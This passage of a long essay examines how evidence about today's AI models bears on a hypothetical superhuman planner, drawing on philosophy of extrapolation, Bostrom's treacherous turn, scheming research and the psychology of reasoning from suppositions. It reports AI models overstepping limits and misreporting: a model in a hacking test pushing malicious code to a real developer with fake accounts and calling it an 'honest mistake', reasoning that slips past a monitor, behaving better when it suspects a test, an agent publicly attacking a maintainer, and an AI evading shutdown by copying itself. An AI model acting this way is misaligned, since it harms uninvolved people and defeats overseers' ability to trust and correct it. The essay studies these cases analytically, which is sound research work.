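A and B each need a bridge premise, supported by evidence, to draw conclusions about A's planner from today's assistants. Biologists face the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn how it affects people.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers study one population (the model) because they can't directly study the one they care about (the target), and the two almost certainly differ in ways that affect the result. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also get more cancer, but something else about those people might explain it, and testing this on volunteers would be unethical. So researchers had to work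 out whether people were more like rats or more like mice.

One policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this policy, oddly, makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, since they know of no differences. Someone who expects future AI to be harmless only because no AI has yet seized power is relying on simple induction.

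A stricter policy is to extrapolate only when the same causes operate in both populations. But to know that rats and people are alike in the ways that matter, researchers seem to need to know already how aflatoxins work in people, in which case the rat studies would be unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

Steel proposes a solution called "comparative process tracing". Researchers first work out the process in the model step by step, then compare it with the target only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ in a way that matters. For example, the body breaks down aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and people, but in the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, whereas rats and people don't. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. He concludes that the rat is the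 better model, although nobody had traced the whole process in a living person.

*Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) sets out the theorem behind the method. Suppose aflatoxins raise the risk of cancer in rats, and none of the routes by which they act on rats lowers it. Then they also raise the risk among humans if at least some humans have the same mechanism with nothing blocking it. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it doesn't apply if some routes raise the risk and others lower it.

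Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that Steel hasn't escaped the circle. The comparison relied on studies of human cells, and they argue that once researchers had those, the rats were redundant. That seems too strong, because mutations in cultured cells don't show that a person will get cancer. The rats showed what the mutations lead to in a whole animal.

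The warning about false confidence is harder to answer. Doctors once had a plausible account of why drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats should prevent sudden death, but the drugs set off a mechanism that nobody suspected. In a trial of 1,827 heart attack survivors, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo.

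AI researchers are worse off than the biologists because they have no part of A's planner to test. But they know what A has asked them to suppose, and they can use it to work out where the planner would differ from today's assistants. Today's assistants obey through roughly this process: training gives the model certain dispositions, the model forms a picture of its situation, including what it could get away with, and then it acts. B can know without examining a planner that its picture of its situation would certainly be different, because A has supposed a machine that foresees what people will do.

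B then has to find out whether the difference matters. Researchers can test this now by giving current models a good opportunity to disobey. If the models still obey, B has some initial support for a bridge premise.

### "Nearly no data"

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that language models are the wrong systems to study. By AGI, Ruthenis means a system that models the world and pursues goals as people do, but with inhuman processing power and values. Ruthenis considers humans the best available model for such a system, and points out that clever people can outwit others and that groups whose values differ only slightly have tried to wipe each other out.

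Optimists reply that language models contain no hidden schemer and that ordinary training could never produce one, as Belrose and Pope argued at about the same time. Ruthenis accepts this about language models but argues that something that can't plan in secret isn't an AGI, so the optimists have shown only that language models aren't AGIs, not that AGIs would be safe. Ruthenis thought that developers could scale up language models a thousandfold without ending the world, provided they kept the training methods of the time. But Ruthenis also thought these models would never do "anything really interesting", such as inventing new fields of science, because "this upper bound on risk is also an upper bound on capability".

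In practice, Ruthenis worries about a premise shift that takes years. A researcher correctly concludes that current models are safe and stops thinking about it. Later, the researcher finds a small design change that removes some limitation but also removes the property that made the models safe. The researcher still thinks of the new system as a language model with a tweak, and still believes that language models are safe.

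Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made two objections in the comments. One was that AI could be enormously useful without being smarter than people. Systems about as capable as a human researcher, but a hundred times faster and cheap to run, could do more alignment research in a year than people had done so far. Evidence about such systems would therefore matter even if people could learn nothing from it about a superintelligence. Another commenter answered that an AI as smart as a person could still be dangerous if it could plot.

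Greenblatt's other objection was that a language model might be unable to do any serious planning within a single pass through its network, which produces one small piece of text, but able to do a great deal by writing its reasoning down in what researchers call a chain of thought. Such a system could be powerful while doing all its plotting in text that people could read, as long as it didn't hide messages there. Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that AI capable of automating research would be like this, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher.

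Greenblatt also called "nearly no data" an overstatement and expected careful experiments on current models to yield significant evidence. Ruthenis partly agreed, admitting that the title might have been clickbait and that current systems provide some information about how training shapes a model. This left the narrower claim that people have little evidence that AGI will share the limits of today's models. That claim is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to sceptics who cite those limits and optimists who rely on them.

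### Ruthenis's prediction and the mathematics of 2026

If Ruthenis's argument is right, scaled-up language models will not make great discoveries. By late 2026, AI models had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results refute the prediction only if those models are language models in Ruthenis's sense.

GPT-6 Astra, which solved the last unsolved problem on FrontierMath's hardest level, is at least a descendant of the 2023 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, could read Astra's full chain of thought while it worked through long tasks with software tools. So Astra reasons in text, as Greenblatt imagined, though this doesn't show how much planning it can do within a single pass. Some of the other results came from unreleased models, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how much their training differs from that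 of the 2023 models.

If systems like these count as language models, the prediction has done badly. They may not have invented whole new fields, but solving a problem that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades is surely "really interesting". The mathematical results don't strictly refute the argument, because Ruthenis conceded to Greenblatt that language models with added structure and slight changes "may not be 'mere LLMs'". But Ruthenis had a hunch that models would need a prohibitive amount of computing power to become general by writing out their reasoning, and that hunch now looks poor.

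If a model that reasons at length and uses tools is no longer a "mere" language model, then Ruthenis's assurance that language models are safe doesn't apply to it. So someone who uses this exception to defend the prediction can't also use the assurance to dismiss the risks of models like Astra.

### A clean record that misleads

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described how a good safety record could mislead people. He imagined early driverless cars and military drones causing accidents through poor judgement, and smarter versions causing fewer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. They test each new system in a confined environment, and it behaves well. But a clever enough system with goals its makers would reject has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they would otherwise change it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to achieve those goals despite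 its makers, it stops cooperating. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

Some arithmetic shows how the value of a clean record depends on capability. Suppose that, before testing a system, B thinks it equally likely to have good goals or bad ones. A system with good goals always passes B's tests. If one with bad goals is clumsy and manages to pass only 10% of the time, then a pass raises the probability that the goals are good to

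1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

If a system with bad goals can recognise the tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

So a record that is good evidence about a weak system may be almost worthless about a strong one.

Bostrom's case treats bad goals as a possibility but doesn't show that the planner would have them. It also assumes that the system gives nothing away while it is still learning to deceive. If skill at deception grows gradually, researchers should see clumsy attempts first. They would then have to avoid training away the clumsiness while leaving the deception.

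### From present misbehaviour to future danger

In "Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks" (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that present misbehaviour is already a bad sign. He considered language models and programs that learn to play games. A well-known example of such a program is a boat-racing one from 2016 that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Dung concluded that misalignment can be hard to detect, predict and fix, that it doesn't depend on any particular design or way of training, and that machine learning produces it by default. He inferred that more capable systems would do more harm when misaligned and be harder to align.

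Dung's claim about design is a useful bridge premise. If a poison harmed rats, hamsters and monkeys, researchers would be more worried about people than if it harmed only rats. Similarly, a fault that appears in very different kinds of AI is more likely to appear in the next kind, which partly answers Ruthenis. But Dung's examples all came from systems much weaker than A's planner, and some of their faults may come from a lack of ability. He also observed that misalignment tends to make systems less useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix it. To show that alignment gets harder as capability grows, he would have to show that the difficulties grow faster than developers' ability to deal with them.

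In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and co-authors questioned the evidence for AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers had been impressed by anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace, who raised a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied video recordings and found that Nim was often just responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and his co-authors thought that scheming researchers likewise attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that some of their studies had no proper control condition.

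This criticism is about whether the finding is true of today's models, which correspond to the rats in Steel's comparison. A finding has to be true of rats before anyone can ask whether it carries over to people. The criticism doesn't show that models never scheme, and it applies equally to people who treat a few pleasant conversations as proof that models don't.

One reason to be careful with evidence from today's systems is the way examples are selected. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes what its researchers found that summer when they set out to "actively look for" serious misbehaviour in models from six developers. Such a search can show what models are able to do, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. The same post mentions an unstaged case in which a volunteer who maintained a popular software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent,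 and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The case is striking, but a single case can't show how often agents behave this way either.

### The July incident

Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026, the institute was testing models' hacking skills with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven models took part in 122 runs, and that in 10 of them a model took unauthorized action on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

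In the worst case, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. After permitted methods failed, it looked for software that the network might use. It found a project run by a real developer unconnected to the test, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When someone pointed out the problem, it called the code an "honest mistake" and tried to add it again. The developer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

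During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this belief explained the attack. They stopped a copy of the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, added to the model's notes up to 16 statements or hints that the developer was real, and let the run continue in a simulation.

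With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25. So a model's answers to questions about right and wrong may be poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task.

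Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real projects have. All the bad reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training had rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions helped it finish a task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lacked details of the training.

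This partly supports Greenblatt. The plotting took place in text, and the researchers say they could not have understood the incident without reading it. But readable reasoning is less useful if the model has reasoned its way to a false justification. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable.

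### Two readings of the same improvement

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such attacks were. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Company | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
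| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) behaved far better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the models behaved well for that reason.

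The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the planner. If training has given the models a stronger disposition to respect limits, B can hope that it will survive in more capable systems. If the models behave well because they notice they are being tested, the improvement may disappear when the test ends, and a planner would be very good at noticing tests. This needn't involve a secret plan of the kind Bostrom described, since a model might have learned to be more careful in situations that look like safety tests. Both explanations could be partly true.

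Russo pointed out, in discussing Steel's method, that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so researchers can't tell from the pattern alone which one is at work. That applies here, and repeating the same test won't help. Researchers need a test for which the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as one that the models don't recognise.

Researchers can't tell whether a model suspects a test just by checking whether it mentions one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers later asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have suspected a test without writing that down.

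OpenAI's results showed the opposite trend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that Astra attacked more often than the company's two earlier models. Here too, Astra may be more willing to attack, or it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. If that is why it attacked more, 32% overstates what it would do in a real exercise. So a model's record may look too good if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, or too bad if it thinks the victims are imaginary.

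GPT-5.5's score of zero is a milder version of the misleading record Bostrom describes. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, the main reason it gave was practical obstacles. Anyone who took the zero as proof of restraint would have been badly surprised by its successors. Nothing in the result suggests that GPT-5.5 was hiding anything, though, and it may just have been less able to carry out an attack.

### Mechanisms and trends

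The obstacles suggest a shared mechanism that could support a bridge premise. If a model holds back mainly because an attack is difficult, a more capable successor with the same dispositions should attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the rises from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to Astra. A can apply this reasoning to the planner, since most obstacles would be small for it, but only if A also gives a reason to think the planner would have those dispositions.

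Greater capability can also reduce misbehaviour, because a more capable model may better understand what its instructions allow and which people are real. When Sol and Astra held back, the reason they gave was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Greater capability therefore raises the attack rate in one way and may lower it in another, and Steel's theorem excludes such cases. So the theorem doesn't let A conclude that a more capable model will attack more, or B conclude that it will attack less.

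A mechanism is more convincing if it explains how the parts of a process are related. The 2026 review *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* describes an influential theory that analogies are stronger when based on shared relations rather than isolated similarities. On that view, fluent English and similar chips would do little to support an analogy between the planner and today's assistants. The analogy would be much stronger if training rewarded both for finishing tasks and failed to penalise convenient mistakes about who might get hurt.

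A trend across generations can support a bridge premise even if nobody knows the mechanism, but trends don't always continue. Someone who had seen only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would have expected Anthropic's next model to attack very often, but Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs. Which model behaves better can also depend on the test. Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's own hacking tests but worse in the UK institute's simulations, so anyone forecasting the next model's behaviour has to specify which behaviour they are extrapolating.

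Low rates should also be interpreted carefully. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, but if the runs were independent, a model that attacked 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing the same result. A company that ran such a model millions of times could see thousands of attacks.

A falling rate of misbehavior also doesn't guarantee a falling risk, because more capable models can do more harm each time they misbehave. If a new model misbehaves one-sixtieth as often as the old one but does a hundred times as much harm each time, the expected harm goes up. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called its earlier model Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" so far but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose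 clients go to more dangerous places.

Howick and colleagues suggest another way to deal with uncertain extrapolation, by introducing a treatment slowly and adjusting it according to what happens. AI developers can do the same with each new model. This is close to Christiano's case for small steps, and it too helps only while developers can trust their tests.

Developers can also limit their claims. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on Mythos Preview in April 2026 and amended it three days later to clarify that some of its statements concerned only failures similar to those already found in that model, and "not all future alignment risks".

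## Why do people lose hold of a supposition?

B agreed to imagine a machine that plans better than any human but, a few sentences later, was arguing about chatbots. Psychology offers partial explanations, but most come from experiments on picture cards, elections and cigarettes, not AI. The most direct evidence about AI comes from a set of interviews conducted for another purpose.

### Supposing and learning

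In standard probability theory, supposing that something is true should lead you to the same estimates as learning only that it is true. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people reason this way.

In the first experiment, 40 Princeton undergraduates looked at five decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck, and a green or a yellow square. The cards went by too fast to count. After seeing a deck, each student shuffled it and drew a card without looking. For half of the students, the experimenter uncovered part of the card, such as a green square, and asked how likely it was that the hidden part showed a dog. The experimenter showed the other students nothing and asked how likely a dog was, *supposing* that the square was green.

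A second experiment used 40 new students and new decks. One deck had 9 green dogs, 2 green ducks, 1 yellow dog and 8 yellow ducks. Half of those cards show dogs, but 9 of the 11 green ones do, so someone who sees or supposes a green square should put the chance of a dog at about 82%.

The students who supposed were less accurate than those who learned. They missed the right answer by an average of 16 percentage points in the first experiment, compared with 9 (d = 0.93, a large effect), and by 21 compared with 13 in the second. But the two groups' average estimates were almost identical in both experiments. So the experiments show that people reason less accurately from a supposition, but not that a supposition shifts their estimates less.

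The third experiment does show that. It asked 60 students about swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. Learners watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in another. Supposers answered matching questions, but they only supposed the first state's result and saw no lookup. A control group judged only the second state.

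| Group | Average estimate for the second state |
|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 0.64 |
| Supposed the first result | 0.53 |
| Heard nothing about a first state | 0.51 |

The gap between learning and supposing was large (d = 0.99), while the gap between supposing and hearing nothing was too small to distinguish from chance. The people asked to suppose something answered almost as if they hadn't been asked. In B's earlier arithmetic, this would be like giving 0.0608, the overall risk of catastrophe, to someone who had asked for 0.3, the risk if capable AI is built. The full premise shift would give 0.001 instead.

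Zhao and colleagues suggest that supposers may have failed to imagine what really believing the supposition would be like. They ask whether you could predict what else you would come to believe if lions turned up in your neighbourhood. A more mundane explanation is that learners in the card experiments presumably still had the green square in view while answering, whereas supposers had to keep it in mind. Also, by the fifth election question, learners had seen real results from five states and might have picked up how well Clinton did in general. That could account for some of the 0.64, but not for the card results, where every deck was new. The groups were also small, with 20 students each.

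People can be slow to adjust their probabilities even when they are told something is true rather than asked to suppose it. In *Category-based updating*, Zhao and Osherson (2014) told people that one possible outcome had been ruled out, and found that their probabilities for the most salient events seemed to "stick". If this carries over to reasoning about AI, B might keep relying on vivid memories of forgetful chatbots while supposing an AI that doesn't forget, but neither study included questions about AI.

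### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People also tend to accept an argument because they agree with where it ends up, which psychologists call belief bias. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives an example:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

Many people call this argument valid because its conclusion is obviously true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The premises imply that some *cigarettes* are not *addictive*, which most people would reject.

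*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments on how belief affects people's judgments of whether a conclusion follows. According to *Logic and Belief* (2015), a Futility Closet blog post about the study, 92% of people accepted a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 46% accepted it if it followed and 8% if it didn't. So people did use logic, but mainly on conclusions they found unbelievable. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* says later studies replicated the bias.

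One explanation is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. A rival explanation is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. What participants in the 1983 study said while they worked gives some support to selective scrutiny. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* (1999) notes that those who started from the conclusion were more swayed by belief, while those who started from the premises reasoned better.

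Overriding a belief also takes effort. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and found them slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

Psychologists disagree about what belief bias does. It might make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or it might only make them more willing to say "valid" when they like the conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how a 2010 reanalysis raised the second possibility and called the existing theories into question.

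None of these arguments was about AI, and belief bias is different from a premise shift, but it could help one go unnoticed. If B already believes that AI won't take over, "chatbots lose track of long tasks" leads to a conclusion B likes, so B has little reason to check whether the chatbots belong in the argument. Someone who expects disaster has just as little reason to check whether the planner was ever supposed to be good at hacking. Evans and colleagues found more bias on invalid arguments than on valid ones. If AI debates are similar, both sides will err more by accepting bad arguments for their own view than by rejecting good arguments against it.

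### White bears and barking cats

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, mainly in Uzbekistan. Many of them couldn't read. He told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears are there. One man answered that he had seen a black bear and never any other kind. "We always speak only of what we see," he said. When Luria pressed him to go by the words alone, he replied that only someone who had been there could answer.

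Luria thought that unschooled people reasoned from experience and that schooling and collective work taught them to reason from premises. But this man also said that if someone of sixty or eighty had seen a white bear and told people about it, that person could be believed. He could evidently reason hypothetically, since this is a conditional about a witness who may not exist, but he didn't accept Luria as a witness.

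Small children can also reason from a premise they know is false, if an adult sets up the problem as a game. Maria Dias and Paul Harris gave children problems with premises that contradicted what they knew, such as "All cats bark. Rex is a cat. Does Rex bark?" Children did better when the problem was part of make-believe play than when an adult just stated it. Three further experiments showed that the pretending helped, rather than the toys. *Reality or Fantasy*, a companion paper, reported the same result from three more experiments.

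Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005), in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, then compared five-year-olds with and without experience of school, including middle-class schoolchildren in England and Brazil. Presenting the problems as fantasy eliminated the difference between the groups. That makes Luria's explanation look doubtful, or at least incomplete. His villagers may have been able to follow the argument but unwilling to make claims about bears they hadn't seen, though results from five-year-olds are weak evidence about adults.

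A barking cat may also be easier to suppose than a superhuman planner. *A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* proposes that people find it easier to reason to a false conclusion from clearly false premises than from fairly believable ones, because they can more easily set aside what they know. Everyone knows that cats don't bark, but A's planner might one day exist, and B used something a little like it that morning, so B may find it harder to set aside what they know.

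### AI researchers and the "CEO AI"

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked them to imagine very capable systems. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates's team randomly selected 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to two large machine learning conferences, and chose the other five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes those five as generally more senior people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful.

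The invitation to the interviews in *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (Gates, 2022) didn't mention risk, so that it wouldn't attract only people who were already worried. Gates still heard only from those who agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes, most of them men and many senior graduate students. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, so the "current progress" the interviewees had in mind was GPT-3's.

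Gates first asked whether and when there would be AI with the abilities of, say, a chief executive. Three quarters of respondents said it would come at some point, and 22% thought it never would. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. Like Newport, they were disputing whether the supposition would come true, so this is not a premise shift.

Next, Gates asked the researchers to suppose that the "CEO AI" existed, and that it could make multi-step plans and model the people who were modelling it. Gates asked whether such a system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and whether it would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Many researchers disagreed that it would, while still supposing that it existed. For example, they said that developers would design its goals differently, or that other AI systems would watch it.

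Two replies came closer to B's mistake. Some researchers said people could physically stop the machine, and Gates answered that an AI that reasoned as well as a person might see this coming and copy itself elsewhere. Others proposed not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down, but Gates thought it would work this out from dealing with the real world. In both cases the researchers seem to have accepted that the machine understands people, then pictured one that doesn't notice the off switch. But a researcher who thought developers could keep a clever planner ignorant of one fact would be making a claim about design, and could fairly argue for it.

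Nobody knows how common such slips were, because the project sorted answers by topic and not by whether the speaker stuck to the supposition. Interviewees who thought AGI would never come were also less likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions, which may be a sign of such slips. If everyone had answered strictly within the supposition, their doubts about whether it would come true needn't have mattered. But the same opinion could explain both answers. Someone who thinks machines will always do roughly what their programmers tell them might doubt both AGI and the danger.

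Some people doubted the supposition but still reasoned from it. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist put general AI at least 50 years away and thought it very unlikely to come from current methods. When asked about the CEO AI, they "completely" agreed that it would fail to do what its designers intended, because people could never settle on what its goal should be.

The neuroscientist also mentioned that tiny changes to a picture could make a 2022 image-recognition program give wildly different answers. Gates pointed out that this differed from a planner working against people. The neuroscientist replied that the example only illustrated how easily such failures already happen, and expected them to be much worse in a general AI that dealt with people over long periods. That expectation is a bridge premise, and it may be a weak one, since a more capable system might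 not be so easily fooled, but Gates could see it and argue with it. A single transcript isn't enough to tell how often researchers make such a premise explicit.

### Refusing and forgetting

It can be reasonable to refuse a supposition. In everyday life people mostly reason from things they believe to some degree, and an unsupported premise deserves little weight. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) reports that many researchers no longer think it appropriate for experiments to ask people to assume premises and decide what necessarily follows. People who seemed to reason poorly in 1983 may partly have been sensibly declining to ignore what they knew.

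Some of Gates's interviewees declined in this way. They said they would need to know what kind of AGI it was before discussing its safety, or that nobody could predict how future systems would fail until those systems were closer. Gates had some sympathy with the second answer, and said that people worrying about AI in the 1950s could have made little progress because they didn't know about deep learning.

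Someone who refuses a supposition doesn't go on to draw conclusions from it. Luria's villager said that he couldn't say what colour the bears of Novaya Zemlya were, not that they were black. But B accepted the planner and then said that it couldn't take over. If B had said, "I can't tell you anything about a machine like that," A might have found it unhelpful but could not have called it a premise shift. However, someone who refuses because nobody can know what a superintelligence would do can't then claim either that it would be harmless or that it would kill everyone.

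### Testing the shift directly

An experiment could separate these possibilities. All participants would read the same supposition, about an AI that plans and carries out year-long projects better than any human team. Half of them, chosen at random, would also read a true news story about a current model losing track of a long project. The rest would read a story of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the construction of a data centre. Everyone would then estimate how likely the supposed AI was to evade a shutdown and explain why, or decline to answer. Finally, they would write down from memory what the supposed AI could do.

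The supposition rules out an AI that loses track of long projects, so the story about one shouldn't change anybody's estimate.

| What participants do | Effect of the story on their estimates | What they write from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the supposition | None | The AI as described |
| Forget the supposition | Lower | A weaker AI |
| Remember it but use the excluded fact | Lower | The AI as described |
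| Refuse the supposition | No estimate given | The AI as described, with a reason for declining |

A matching version would test for the worriers' mistake. In it, the supposed AI plans extremely well but cannot break into other computers, and the news story is about a current model that can. If readers of that story think the supposed AI is more likely to escape, they are crediting it with an ability that the supposition ruled out.

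The experimenters should present the news story as part of a separate task, since participants might otherwise assume they were meant to use it. They should also recruit both sceptics and worriers, and ask each person at the end how likely such an AI is to exist someday, to see whether people who doubt it are more easily swayed. With about 175 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.3 standard deviations).

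Researchers could also borrow from Dias and Harris and present the AI to some participants as part of a story. Make-believe might help adults keep to the supposition, as it helped the children. But it might also lead them to expect the AI to rebel, as machines tend to do in science fiction.

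## Do experts disagree about how capable AI will be, or about what capable AI would do?

Gates's interviews couldn't show how often experts accept a supposition about capable AI and then reason about something weaker. Forecasts of economic growth make the question easier to study because economists have to give numbers. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates reaches almost a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

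The economist Tom Cunningham thinks forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ mostly because forecasters make different assumptions about the technology. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts with the assumptions behind each. In 2024, Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. He calculated this by multiplying the estimated share of US tasks exposed to AI (20%) by the estimated share of those that firms could profitably automate (23%). He forecast about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. In their model, growth rises to about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

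These two results are compatible. Acemoglu could accept that full automation would bring 18% growth, and Korinek and Suh could accept that automating 4.6% of tasks would bring almost none. They would then disagree only about how much AI will be able to do.

One case on Cunningham's own list fits less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his figure. The formula also includes how many tasks are worth automating and how much firms save by automating them, so the gap may not reflect a disagreement about what AI can do. The 30% figure comes from a model built by Ege Erdil and others, but Erdil has said he doesn't personally predict 30% annual growth in the US over the next ten years.

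### Do economists picture something weaker?

Steven Byrnes, who criticised "AI is easy to control", offered a different explanation in 2025. He thinks many economists have never considered AGI as a possibility, so when someone asks them about it they substitute something weaker, and may even call that "AGI" without realising. Cunningham's forecasters, by contrast, could in principle notice that they are assuming different things.

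Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, software and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, doing research and learning new skills. Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. Because AGI isn't human, they classify it as capital, alongside equipment such as injection-moulding machines, which nobody expects to start a company or seize power.

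Byrnes also thinks economists wrongly expect the market for AGI to settle at a stable price. Over time, extra workers don't drive wages down, because there is always more worth doing, and products tend to get cheaper as firms make more of them. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so as firms made more of it, it would get cheaper and still have work to do, and firms would then make even more. Finally, Byrnes complains that economics teaches people to think about mutually beneficial trade, and so not to ask whether a much more powerful party would trade at all.

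One reader objected that most academics doubt superintelligence will arrive in the next decade, so economists' doubts don't need a special explanation. Byrnes answered that people routinely plan for the climate of 2050 or 2100, and that anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would think about it constantly. Another reader thought most of the economists Byrnes quoted were discussing narrow AI. A third said economists leave out AI that launches coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of it. This reader also quoted Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes had criticised, as saying that AI isn't well described as an increase in either labour or capital alone.

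Byrnes replied that the explanation wasn't aimed at economists who doubt AGI will be built but think it would have extreme effects, and conceded that it might be wrong about what other economists were thinking. But an economics professor supported it, reporting that colleagues tacitly assume AI will always be a tool that people use.

One commenter in the discussion clearly made this mistake, arguing that AI couldn't replace physical labour because current language models aren't suited to it. Byrnes cited the definition of AGI, which includes operating robots, and the commenter agreed that the argument failed. But nothing suggests that the commenter was an economist, and one case is little evidence of how often economists make this mistake.

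If Cunningham is right, forecasters who assume the same AI capabilities should mostly agree about the effects, whereas if Byrnes is right, many economists should give modest forecasts no matter how capable an AI they are told to assume.

### A survey with the capability stated

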